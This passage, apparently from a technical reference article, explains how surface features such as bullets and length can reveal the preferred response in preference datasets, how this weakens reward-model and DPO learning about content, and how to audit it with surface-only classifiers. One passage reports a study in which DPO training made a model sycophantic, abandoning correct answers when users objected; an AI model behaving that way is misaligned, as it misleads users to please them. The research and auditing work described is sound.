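# Artifact separability in preference datasets: when surface features alone reveal the preferred response

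## What it means for surface features to give away the preferred response

Artifact separability is how well a classifier can tell preferred from dispreferred responses in a dataset using only surface features, such as length, bullet points, headings or stock phrases. Developers use these datasets to teach language models what a good answer is. If the preferred responses are also the longer or bulleted ones, a model can fit the data by learning to favor length and bullets, and may learn little about what makes an answer good.

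### Preference pairs and how training uses them

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Developers collect comparisons because many qualities are hard to score directly. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training from human feedback, Lambert shows two models' short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Most people can answer without being able to write a good poem or give one a numerical score.

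The label can come from people, a model or a fixed rule. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) examined three widely used datasets with different labellers. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) takes its labels from Reddit upvotes. For Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, crowdworkers chatted with a model and marked the better of two replies. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored four model responses to each prompt. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used a fixed rule instead of a judge. They took every chosen response from one model and every rejected response from the next smaller model in the same family, assuming the larger model is usually better.

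Training then follows one of two routes. In the first, a reward model scores each response, and the difference between the two scores determines the model's estimate of how likely the labeller is to prefer the first response. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable under the model. Developers then use the reward model to steer a language model towards responses that score well. The second route, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model without a reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring both probabilities against those given by a frozen copy of the starting model.

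On both routes, the label records which response won but not why. Any feature that regularly differs between preferred and rejected responses can therefore explain the labels.

A *surface feature* is a property of a response that one can identify without judging what the response says, such as its length, punctuation, use of headings or a stock apology at the start. *Content* is what the response says or does, including its claims, its reasoning and whether it complies with the request. An *artifact* is a surface feature that predicts the label because of how the dataset was made, not because it makes a response better. To measure artifact separability, one trains a classifier on surface features alone (a surface-only classifier) and checks how often it picks the chosen response on held-out pairs.

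### Three pairs for one prompt

Suppose the prompt asks whether water boils at a higher or lower temperature in the mountains, and how that affects cooking pasta. The correct answer is that it boils at a lower temperature, so pasta takes longer. Here are three invented pairs.

| Pair | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Surface-only | • Water boils at a lower temperature. • Pasta needs more time. | Water boils at a lower temperature. Pasta needs more time. |
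| Confounded | • Water boils at a lower temperature. • Pasta needs more time. | Water boils at a higher temperature. Pasta needs less time. |
| Counterexample | Water boils at a lower temperature. Pasta needs more time. | • Water boils at a higher temperature. • Pasta needs less time. |

In the surface-only pair, the words are identical, so only the bullets can account for the label. In the confounded pair, either correctness or bullets could account for the label, and the pair alone is not enough to tell which. In the counterexample pair, a preference for bullets leads to the wrong choice, and only content accounts for the label.

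Whether surface features predict the label depends on the whole dataset, while whether two responses differ only on the surface can be checked by reading that pair. In a dataset of 1,000 surface-only pairs where the bulleted version won 500 times and the plain version won 500 times, a classifier that counts bullets does no better than chance. In a dataset of 1,000 confounded pairs, where the preferred response is always the correct one and always has more bullets, the same classifier scores 100%, even though every pair contains a real difference in correctness. If 200 of those pairs are replaced with counterexample pairs, where the correct response is still preferred but has fewer bullets, the classifier's accuracy drops to 80%, while a reader who checks the facts still gets every pair right.

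The names "confounded" and "counterexample" are correct here only if the chosen responses in the dataset usually have bullets. In a dataset where plain prose is usually preferred, the second and third rows of the table would swap names.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, put the dataset-level property into a formula. For a feature f that a response either has or lacks, they define

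Acc_f = P(only the chosen response has f) + ½ · P(both have f, or neither does).

The second term accounts for ties, where a classifier that looks only at f must guess. If only the chosen response has bullets in 60% of pairs, only the rejected one in 10%, and the remaining 30% are ties, Acc_f is 0.60 + 0.15, or 75%. When the feature goes with the rejected response, they flip the direction, so the figure never falls below 50%. They want 50% for every feature to which the trained model should be indifferent. Responses can still contain bullets, as long as the bullets carry no information about which response won. Acc_f measures one feature at a time, whereas artifact separability covers whatever a classifier can extract from all the surface features together. Other researchers express the same idea in bits of "usable information".

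### History: classifiers that saw half the input

The idea comes from natural language inference, a task in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In 2018 two groups trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone, which should have made the task close to impossible. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got 67.0% on SNLI, a large dataset for the task, where always guessing the most common label gets 34.3%. Crowdworkers had written the hypotheses to fit given labels and had fallen into habits, such as negating something to make a contradiction or adding a purpose clause to make a neutral sentence. Some of the habits resemble the worked example in the workers' instructions. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only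 Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and significantly beat the most-common-label baseline on six, with the largest relative gains where people had written the hypotheses. On several datasets the hypothesis alone gave no improvement. Gururangan and colleagues also pointed out that artifacts do not make any particular example incorrect, because the fault lies in the distribution of the sample. The same distinction applies in preference data between a single pair and the whole dataset.

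"Artifact separability" is a descriptive phrase, not an established term. The closest wording is probably from Curci and colleagues, who write that chosen and rejected responses can become "trivially separable using only surface-level features". The established terms overlap but are not synonyms. An *annotation artifact* is a pattern left in the data by the way people produced them, and Zhang and colleagues, in the checklist paper, extended the term to preference datasets. A *shortcut* is an artifact that a model exploits. A *spurious feature*, for Curci and colleagues, is any property that should not influence the trained model, whether or not it predicts the label. *Format bias*, the subject of *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), is a human or model judge's preference for certain formats. A judge with a format bias will tend to produce artifacts, but artifacts also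 arise without a judge.

### How artifacts get into the data

Surface features give away the preferred response most directly when different authors write the two sides. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models had written a text, and it reached 97.1% accuracy, against 20% for guessing. The classifier read the full text, so not all of that signal is surface in the sense used here. However, shuffling the words of each response barely reduced accuracy, so much of the signal is in word choice rather than argument. Formatting contributes less, since accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4% when the researchers told four instruction-tuned models to write plain text without lists or bold. But when one model produced all the responses under different sampling settings, the classifier never reached 60% on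 a two-way choice.

So a dataset in which author and label coincide has a problem before anyone judges anything. Curci and colleagues work out the size of it for a fixed pair of generators. If the model that writes the chosen responses uses a feature at rate p and the model that writes the rejected ones uses it at rate q, then

Acc_f = ½ + ½ · |p − q|.

If 80% of one model's responses and 30% of the other's contain bullets, the label can be predicted from bullets alone 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs does not help, because the gap between the two models stays the same. Measuring predictability only across the whole dataset can also miss the problem. For example, the first model might use headings 60 percentage points more often on mathematics prompts and 60 points less often on coding prompts, with equally many of each. Headings would then have no predictive value across the dataset,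 but they would predict the label 80% of the time within each subject, and a model that can recognise a coding question can use that.

Real datasets have this structure. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that the open model Olmo 3 was trained with DPO on 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one, alongside 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 judged. After DPO on the Qwen pairs alone, the model showed sycophantic agreement, abandoning a correct answer when the user objected, 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% after DPO on the same pairs with the labels reversed. They found no overt case of this behaviour in the data. The result shows how a difference between two models can run through a whole dataset while each pair looks harmless.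 It is not evidence about bullets or length, because sycophancy is a matter of content.

Human-written responses can create the same split. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a dataset in which experts wrote the chosen response in 91.0% of 5,386 pairs, and several models wrote the rejected responses. The paper reasonably presents this figure as a sign that expert judgment grounds the preferences, but it also means that any stylistic difference between those experts and language models will correlate with the label.

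Dataset builders accept surface features that give away the preferred response partly because they need contrast in quality within each pair. The *Olmo 3* (2025) report describes early attempts to improve the preference data by using better generators. These attempts brought no gain, likely because all the responses were so good that the difference between chosen and rejected meant little. Pairing a strong model with a weak one restores the contrast, but it also makes the responses differ in style.

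Using many models to generate responses and a judge to choose between them should weaken the link, because no single model then writes all the preferred responses. In the analysis by Curci and colleagues, the link disappears if the judge responds only to content and style is unrelated to quality across the pool. Neither condition is safe to assume. Stronger models may write longer answers, for example, which would tie style to quality. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, sampled one response from Gemma-2-9B and one from Mistral-7B for each prompt and let a reward model choose. Roughly 70% of the chosen responses came from Gemma, so authorship still predicted the choice much better than chance, though less well than the 100% that a rule of always preferring Gemma would give.

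Annotators' tastes are a second source of artifacts. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a collection used to train several popular reward models. When only one response in a pair used list formatting, annotators preferred it 65.5% of the time; when only one used jargon, they preferred it 54.4% of the time. Most of the pairs presumably differed in content too, so these figures don't show whether annotators liked lists or whether better answers tended to use them. A taste creates an artifact only if it is consistent, because careless, erratic ratings favour neither side. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) documents erratic ratings from an annotator who scored a minimal greeting 10, 50 and 100.

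Model judges are consistent, and one judge often labels an entire dataset. To study format bias, Zhang and colleagues removed a given format from responses and asked judges to compare the versions with and without it. These are in effect surface-only pairs, so an indifferent judge would choose each version about 50% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 75.75% of the time, with ties counted as half. They also found cases where bold text led GPT-4 to prefer the response with worse content. Such a pair fits none of the three rows in the table above, because the formatting explains the chosen label even though the other response has better content.

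Finally, some methods deliberately prompt a model for a bad answer. In *RLCD* (2023), one model answers two versions of each prompt, one that pushes towards the wanted quality, such as harmlessness, and one that pushes away from it. The first output is labelled as chosen without being scored. Using one model removes differences between authors, but the two instructions can introduce surface differences of their own. If the prompt for a harmful answer also makes the model terser or changes its opening words, the rejected responses will consistently show those features.

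Separability is not inevitable, and its strength varies. In the human preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, chosen responses average about 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and both refuse at nearly the same rate, around 72–73%. Neither length nor refusal alone does much to distinguish chosen from rejected responses in that data. However, similar averages don't rule out separability, because gaps in opposite directions on different kinds of prompt could cancel out.

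## Theory: how a surface shortcut reduces learning about content

Preference training updates a model most on pairs it ranks wrongly, and very little on pairs it already ranks correctly with confidence. If the model can rank pairs correctly by length or bullets alone, the updates shrink before it has learned much about content. This follows from the training loss formula, and a reward model with only two weights can show it numerically.

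### The loss and the size of each update

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability. Write x for the prompt, y_w for the chosen response, y_l for the rejected one, and r(x, y) for the score of response y. The margin is

m = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l).

The model's probability for the recorded label is σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), which equals 0.5 at a margin of zero and approaches 1 as the margin grows. The loss on the pair is

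L = −log σ(m).

Let θ stand for the model's parameters and ∇ for the gradient, the list of rates at which a quantity changes as each parameter changes. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), so the chain rule gives

∇L = −(1 − σ(m)) · [∇r(x, y_w) − ∇r(x, y_l)].

Gradient descent takes a small step against ∇L. The bracketed term sets the direction of the step, which raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The factor in front, the update weight, scales the step and equals one minus the predicted probability of the correct label. It is 0.5 when the model assigns both labels equal probability and close to 0 when it assigns the correct label a probability near 1.

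DPO has the same structure. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replace the reward model's score with an implicit reward

r̂(x, y) = β · log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the language model in training gives to response y, π_ref(y | x) is the probability from the frozen starting copy, and β is a positive number that controls how strongly training holds the model near that copy. The loss is again −log σ(m), with m now the difference between the two implicit rewards, and its gradient is

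∇L_DPO = −β · σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · [∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x)].

Since σ(−m) = 1 − σ(m), the middle factor is the same update weight. Rafailov and colleagues present this weight as a strength of the method, because without it the language model could degenerate. But it also ends learning early on any pair where surface features alone are enough to identify the preferred response.

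### A reward model with two weights

Suppose the score is r = w_s · s + w_c · c, where s measures a surface feature (say, the number of bullets) and c measures content quality. Both weights start at zero. In every training pair, the chosen response is ahead by 3 on the surface feature and by 1 on content, so all the pairs are confounded. The margin is 3w_s + w_c, and each training step adds a multiple of (3, 1) to the weights (w_s, w_c). The surface weight therefore stays three times as large as the content weight throughout training.

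| Weights (surface, content) | Pair | Margin | Probability of correct label | Update weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Confounded | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9, 0.3 | Confounded | 3 | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| 0.9, 0.3 | Differs only in content | 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.426 |
| 0.9, 0.3 | Counterexample | −2.4 | 0.083 | 0.917 |

When the weights reach 0.9 and 0.3, the update weight on a training pair has fallen to less than a tenth of its starting value. On a counterexample pair, where the better response has three fewer bullets, the model assigns a probability of about 0.92 to the wrong response.

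The model would have learned more from the same content difference if the pairs had not also differed on the surface. A model trained on pairs that differ by 1 in content and not at all on the surface reaches a content weight of about 0.86 in the same number of small steps, and a content weight of 3 by the time its margin is 3. Training the first model longer does not fix the problem. Raising its content weight from 0.3 to 0.6 takes about 18 times as many steps in total and also doubles the surface weight, which lowers the counterexample margin to −4.8.

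A surface-only pair gives the content weight no gradient, whatever the weights are, because its content difference is zero. The whole update goes to the surface weight. If the labels consistently favor bullets, such pairs can strongly train the model to prefer them. If a coin toss decides each label, the average update in the two-weight example instead pulls the surface weight back towards zero. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) derive the average gradient for coin-toss labels in a model of this kind. It is zero when the model scores the two versions equally and grows with the gap between their scores.

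Reweighting pairs cannot fix a dataset made entirely of identical confounded pairs. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, add to the margin a term that measures how well each response fits the intent of the prompt. In their gradient, this term changes the update weight but not the bracket, so every step here would still be a multiple of (3, 1). Reweighting can only help when the data contain pairs whose updates point in a different direction.

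### When no amount of data is enough

The loss in this example depends on the weights only through the sum 3w_s + w_c. Weights of (0.9, 0.3), (1, 0) and (0, 3) all give every training pair a margin of 3, so adding more pairs with the same differences would not distinguish them. On the counterexample pair, however, their margins are −2.4, −3 and +3. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that the data do not determine the quantity of interest. Gradient descent still reaches one solution, but which one depends on the starting point and the sizes of the features.

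Preference data always leave some ambiguity about the reward function, and some of it is harmless. Rafailov and colleagues note that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. The ambiguity between format and content is worse because the competing reward functions give different rankings to responses that the language model may later produce.

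Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, state what the data would need in causal terms. They treat a prompt and its two responses as a treatment, as in a medical trial, and the label as the outcome. The aim is to predict the label that a person would have given to a pair they never saw. The account rests on four assumptions:

- The recorded label is the one that the person would give to that pair (consistency).
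- Nothing unobserved influences both which pair a person sees and which response they prefer (unconfoundedness).
- A limited set of underlying features captures everything about the texts that affects the reward (latent sufficiency).
- Every combination of those features has some chance of appearing in the data (latent positivity).

Under these assumptions, one can predict the label for a new pair from the average label of observed pairs with the same features. Artifact separability threatens the fourth assumption most directly. One can separate the effect of bullets from the effect of correctness only if the data include correct answers without bullets and incorrect answers with them. Separating the effects of two strongly correlated features may take a lot of data, and it is impossible if the correlation is perfect.

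The second assumption can fail too. Medical experts, for instance, may both ask questions that draw jargon-heavy answers and like jargon more than other people do. The hidden cause here is a property of the person, so this is a different sense of "confounding" from the one in "confounded pair".

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also measured how strong but imperfect correlation between features affects accuracy. They took truthfulness and instruction-following scores from UltraFeedback, defined a reward that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, and trained Bradley-Terry models on datasets in which the two scores were correlated to different degrees. As the correlation in training rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs from the same distribution fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on pairs where the correlation was negative fell from 64.5%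 to 57.8%. An ordinary held-out test set would therefore not have shown most of the loss. Both features are content, so the experiment is evidence about correlated features in general rather than about formatting. The correlation in UltraFeedback is 0.63, which is within the range they tested.

The four assumptions are sufficient for identification, not necessary. Data from several sources with different correlations may identify the right features under weaker conditions.

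Surface features can also mislead a model when they correlate only imperfectly with the preferred response. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) shows two ways this happens in DPO, for models whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features, as in the example above. The chosen responses can have more of the surface feature on average, and differences in the surface feature can correlate with differences in content. Both are properties of the data distribution, so collecting more pairs from it does not remove them. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026), a summary of the work, adds that the result holds even when the training data contain no wrong labels.

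The second channel can matter even when bullet count doesn't predict which response is chosen. Suppose that in half the pairs the chosen response has three more bullets and is better by 3 on content, while in the other half it has three fewer bullets and is better by 1. The first training step leaves the surface weight at zero. But as the content weight grows, the margins in the first half grow faster, so those pairs lose their influence on the updates sooner. The second half then pushes the surface weight below zero. With long training, the surface weight tends towards minus one third of the content weight, and the model ranks a bulleted answer below a plain one with slightly worse content.

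The bullets in this example score the 50% that Curci and colleagues ask for, but they still affect the trained model. Balancing the average is worth doing, but it does not remove leakage through the correlation between content and style, as *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) acknowledges of its own method.

### What changes in a real network

A language model computes its features for bullets and correctness with shared parameters, rather than having a separate weight for each, and it learns or reshapes those features as it trains. When a pair differs only in surface features, an update that raises the score of bulleted text can therefore also change how the model scores a correct claim. This change can be for better or worse, because the pair contains no information about which claims are correct.

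The sizes 3 and 1 also depend on the model, since they stand for how strongly its existing representation encodes each difference. A well-trained language model might encode a plain factual error more strongly than a few bullets. The optimizer also matters. Adam, a common choice for language models, rescales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients, so it would grow both weights in the two-weight example at about the same rate. At a margin of 3, both weights would be 0.75, and the counterexample margin would be −1.5, which is better than −2.4 but still wrong.

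*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that learning features evenly is not always an advantage. In the experiment, images of handwritten digits contained an added misleading pixel. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the dominant feature, and plain stochastic gradient descent did better than Muon, an optimizer that makes a model learn features at more even rates. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better.

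Researchers call the underlying effect *gradient starvation*, in which a common feature slows the learning of a rarer but equally informative one. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues coined the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In their simplified network, every example of a class has feature A and one in ten also has feature B, which never appears outside the class. If training stops once the network is 99.99% confident on every example of the class, its confidence on an input with only feature B is at most 72%. They also brightened every dog photograph and darkened every cat photograph in a training set, which still left features such as whiskers and ears to learn from. The network classified altered test images perfectly but got only 43.2% of the unaltered ones right, which is below chance.

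*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines starvation more generally, as occurring when strengthening one feature reduces the trained network's response to another. The paper proves that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength in a linearized network, a simplified model whose outputs depend linearly on its parameters. In a small experiment with an ordinary nonlinear network, shifting the data slightly so that one feature could separate the classes made the network ignore the other. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and switching to Adam did not make the network use the ignored feature again.

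The paper's remedy, spectral decoupling, penalizes large outputs so that one feature alone cannot reduce the loss to nearly zero. On colored digits, where color matched the label in 80–90% of training images but only 10% of test images, it raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. The researchers tuned the penalty with access to the test environment, so developers without that access may not see as large a gain.

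The remedy works there because the digit's shape carries information that its color does not. It would do nothing in the two-weight example, where every pair pushes in the same direction regardless of its update weight. Starvation and non-identifiability can be hard to tell apart because both produce a model that relies on the shortcut. A different training method may fix starvation, but fixing non-identifiability requires different data or outside knowledge about which features matter.

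Most of this work concerns image classifiers or simplified networks. The mechanism should carry over to preference training because the loss has the same form, but its strength in a large language model has to be measured in training runs.

### When a predictable pair still teaches content

Predictable pairs can still teach a model something about content. In the example, the content weight reached 0.3. Given two responses with the same number of bullets, that model would always score the better one higher, though with little confidence. The shortcut does harm when format and content conflict, or when the content signal is too noisy for a small weight to have a reliable effect.

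The outcome changes considerably if just 20% of the pairs in the example are counterexamples. The surface weight rises quickly at first and then falls back towards 0.23, while the content weight keeps growing. The confounded pairs contribute to that growth too. They are as predictable as before, but the surface weight can no longer capture most of what the model learns from them.

When a surface feature predicts only some of the labels, more data can help a model learn a more complicated rule. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as compression, where a learner adopts a complex feature only if better predictions save more bits than it takes to describe the feature. Suppose bullets predict 80% of labels and a content rule predicts all of them. The content rule saves about 0.72 bits per pair, so if it takes 100,000 more bits to describe,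 it is worth adopting after roughly 139,000 pairs. If bullets predict every label, the content rule saves nothing, so no amount of data makes it worth adopting.

DPO can also teach content by raising the probability of the chosen text itself. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that improving the chosen responses consistently improved the trained model, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. A pair with an excellent chosen response might therefore teach content by imitation, even if bullet points alone reveal which response was preferred.

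Imitation brings the format along with the content, however. Assuming that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently, Pan and colleagues show that the policy with the lowest DPO loss is

π_DPO(y | x) ∝ [π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x)]^(1/β) · π_ref(y | x),

where π_w and π_l are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses and ∝ means "proportional to". When β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the starting model, the result is exactly the distribution of the chosen responses, good content and bullets included. But where chosen and rejected responses match in content, the ratio contains only format. If 80% of the chosen responses have bullets and 30% of the rejected ones do, a model that started out using bullets half the time would end up using them about 90% of the time at β = 1. At β = 0.1 it would use them practically always, more often than the chosen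 responses themselves. Real training stops short of this optimum, but the formula gives the direction in which such pairs push.

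## Measurement: classifiers that see only surface features

The harm a shortcut can do depends on how accurately surface features predict the labels in a particular dataset. An auditor can measure that predictive accuracy with a classifier trained on surface features alone. The method is simple, but several easy mistakes produce a misleading score.

### The procedure

1. Write code that counts each feature in a response, such as words, bullets, headings, exclamation marks or a stock apology at the start. The code should read only the response, because other fields in the data can give the label away. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found that the subject field of a widely used fake-news corpus was enough to identify every fake article without reading any of them.

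2. For each pair, subtract one response's counts from the other's. Raw counts mix differences between responses with differences between prompts. Suppose the chosen response has 200 words and the rejected one 100 on one prompt, and on another they have 900 and 700. No single cut-off on word count separates chosen from rejected, but the difference favors the chosen response both times.

3. Toss a coin for each pair to decide which response comes first, and record whether the first response is the chosen one. Many datasets store the chosen response first. Without the coin toss, every pair would have the same label, and a classifier that ignored the features and always answered "first" would score 100%.

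4. Split the data by prompt, so that all pairs for one prompt fall on the same side of the split. Pairs for one prompt may share a response, and a classifier could then do well on a test pair by recognising a response from training. Exact duplicates cause the same problem. In Verma's corpus, 19.4% of test documents also occurred in the training set before de-duplication.

5. Fit a logistic regression to the training pairs. It gives the first response a probability σ(w · d) of being the chosen one, where d lists the differences in counts and w holds one weight per feature. A model with so few weights has little room to memorise noise. If the auditor rescales the features, the scale should come from the training pairs alone, so that nothing about the test pairs leaks into the model.

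6. Measure accuracy on the test pairs, since accuracy on the training pairs includes patterns that the model fitted by luck. An alternative is AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. AUC is safer when one label is more common than the other. After the coin toss the two labels are about equally common, so plain accuracy is easy to interpret.

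7. Add an interval. For accuracy p on n independent pairs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Pairs that share a prompt or an annotator are not independent, and this formula can then make the result look more certain than it is. Resampling whole prompts or whole annotators, a method called the cluster bootstrap, avoids the error.

8. Swap the labels at random within pairs and repeat the whole procedure. Accuracy should fall to about 50%, and its spread over many repeats shows how far luck alone can move the score. A clearly higher figure points to a fault, such as choosing features by their accuracy on the test pairs. Shuffling does not catch duplicates, because each copy gets its own coin toss and memorising one copy no longer helps with the other.

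The result is a small Bradley-Terry reward model whose scores come only from counts.

In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) ran a similar procedure on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that pairs a true and a false answer to each of 790 questions. Their six features cover negation, hedging, word count, average word length and variety of vocabulary. They kept both answers to a question on the same side of each split and got an accuracy of 0.689 and an AUC of 0.715 (95% interval about 0.69 to 0.74). When they swapped labels at random within pairs, the AUC averaged 0.497. They scored each answer separately instead of taking differences, so the accuracy is not directly comparable with the share of pairs that a classifier ranks correctly.

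### Which features to count

A classifier can only measure the features it is given. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports an audit of responses written at five levels of warmth. A classifier using only word count identified the level 23.6% of the time. One using seven counts, including punctuation and pronouns, identified it 43.1% of the time, so an audit limited to length would have missed most of the signal.

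When researchers try many features, some will match the labels by chance. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) write each candidate pattern as a true-or-false test in code. They correct for the number of patterns they try and keep a pattern only if it still predicts the label on a second part of the data.

A longer list of surface features can also include some that depend on content. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinicians' preferences, defines its "surface signal" as length plus clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness. A model using those three features reached a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit for logistic models) of 0.588, compared with 0.731 for the model with all features. Rating completeness requires reading the answer, so the 0.588 does not measure how much length or format matters.

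Even a simple count of negations can reflect an answer's content. TruthfulQA's questions are about common misconceptions, so the right answer is often "no". When Namjoo and colleagues removed both negation features, the AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.592, but they caution that negation is often appropriate in a true answer. Removing only the feature for an opening negation changed almost nothing, because the overall negation count already contained that information. An auditor therefore has to remove all related features together to measure how much a type of feature matters.

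Length can be just as hard to interpret. In the original human comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was the better one 99.3% of the time. *JudgmentBench* then tried reversing which output was longer, but reports that this does not separate length bias from quality, since longer text may contain more useful analysis and regenerating an output can change its quality in other ways.

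A low score does not show that the data are clean either. With one weight per feature, the classifier treats each feature's effect as the same for every prompt, but *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that length was more strongly associated with people's ratings when the prompt was longer or the topic controversial. The auditor can fit separate weights for different kinds of prompt, which also reveals opposite patterns that cancel out across the whole dataset. The classifier still cannot detect features missing from its list, a problem addressed by the audits covered later, which need no preset list.

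### Word-frequency classifiers also read content

A common alternative to hand-picked features is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. It turns a text into a list of word weights, each of which rises with how often the word occurs in the text and falls with how many texts contain it. In Verma's version, a word that occurs tf times in a text, and in df of the N training texts, gets the weight

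(1 + ln tf) · (ln[(1 + N) / (1 + df)] + 1),

before a final step scales every text's list of weights to the same overall size.

A classifier that uses these weights needs no feature list, but it picks up content as well as style. In a dataset with many questions about boiling points, it could learn that "lower" goes with the chosen answer. It can also miss surface features that a bullet counter would catch. Verma's code deletes everything except letters and apostrophes, which removes bullets, and the final scaling step removes most of the effect of length. These choices suited Verma's corpus but would make the code unsuitable for auditing formatting.

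After Verma removed the subject field, the news agency's name and the duplicates, the classifier still had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.981. Deleting the 1,000 most heavily weighted words lowered it only to 0.926. Some of those words reflected the house style of a news agency, such as "said" and the names of weekdays, while others, such as "video" and "featured", came from web publishing. A high score from a TF-IDF classifier on preference data would likewise show that word choice predicts the label, but not whether style, topic or content is responsible.

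### What an accuracy of 0.68 means

Suppose a surface-only classifier has an accuracy of 0.68 on 1,000 held-out pairs in an audit. The standard error is √(0.68 × 0.32 / 1,000), or about 0.015, so the 95% interval is roughly 0.65 to 0.71, assuming independent pairs. A second classifier, given the full text of both responses, scores 0.74 on the same pairs.

Random guessing has an accuracy of 0.50. The surface-only classifier beats that by 0.18 and the full-text classifier by 0.24, so surface features alone achieve three quarters of the full-text classifier's gain over chance. Dividing by the full-text classifier's gain makes datasets easier to compare. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) scales the gaps between its predictors in a similar way, because tasks with more predictable preferences leave more room for a gap.

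It does not follow that three quarters of the pairs are surface-only. Two very different datasets would give the same 0.68:

- All 1,000 pairs differ in content, and the surface features happen to favor the chosen response in 680 of them. None of the pairs is surface-only.
- In 360 surface-only pairs the features always identify the chosen response, and in the other 640 pairs they do no better than a coin toss. The classifier gets 360 + 320 = 680 right, and 36% of the pairs are surface-only.

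The remaining quarter does not measure content either. The full-text classifier can also use bullets and length, and a better full-text classifier might score 0.80, which would cut the surface share from 75% to 60% with no change in the data.

The share is also less certain than either accuracy. If the full-text classifier is right on 130 pairs that the surface-only classifier gets wrong, and the reverse is true for 70 pairs, the 95% interval for the share runs from about 64% to 86%.

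### Usable information and PVI

Accuracy counts a hesitant correct answer the same as a confident one. Usable information takes confidence into account by measuring, in bits, how much an input helps a family of models predict the label. Let X be the input, Y the label and V the family of models. Then

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where

H_V(Y) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)],

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)].

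Here f[X](Y) is the probability that model f assigns to the correct label given the input, and f[∅](Y) is the probability it assigns given a blank. Each H is the lowest average surprise that any model in the family can achieve. Zhang and colleagues, in the checklist paper, estimate both H values by training a small language model once with the input and once without it, then testing both versions on held-out examples.

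The result depends on the model family. The difference in word count between two texts may give a small language model more usable information than the texts themselves, because the model doesn't have to count the words.

Pointwise usable information (PVI) is the same quantity for one example:

PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y),

where g is the model trained without the input and g′ the model trained with it. With balanced labels, g gives each label a probability of 0.5, so the first term is 1 bit and the PVI is 1 + log₂ p, where p is the probability that g′ gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives about 0.85 bits, 0.5 gives 0, and 0.1 gives about −2.3. The maximum is 1 bit, but there is no minimum, so a confident mistake costs far more than a confident success gains.

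The average PVI over held-out pairs estimates the usable information, and overconfidence lowers this estimate. A classifier that is right on 80% of pairs averages about 0.28 bits if it always gives the response it picks a probability of 0.8, but about 0.21 bits if it always gives 0.9.

The share of the signal in surface features also depends on whether it is measured in bits or accuracy. In the worked example, suppose each classifier has the same confidence on every pair, equal to its accuracy. An accuracy of 0.68 then corresponds to about 0.10 bits, and 0.74 to about 0.17 bits. Surface features would account for about 55% of the usable information, compared with 75% of the above-chance accuracy.

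### Four tests of a single feature

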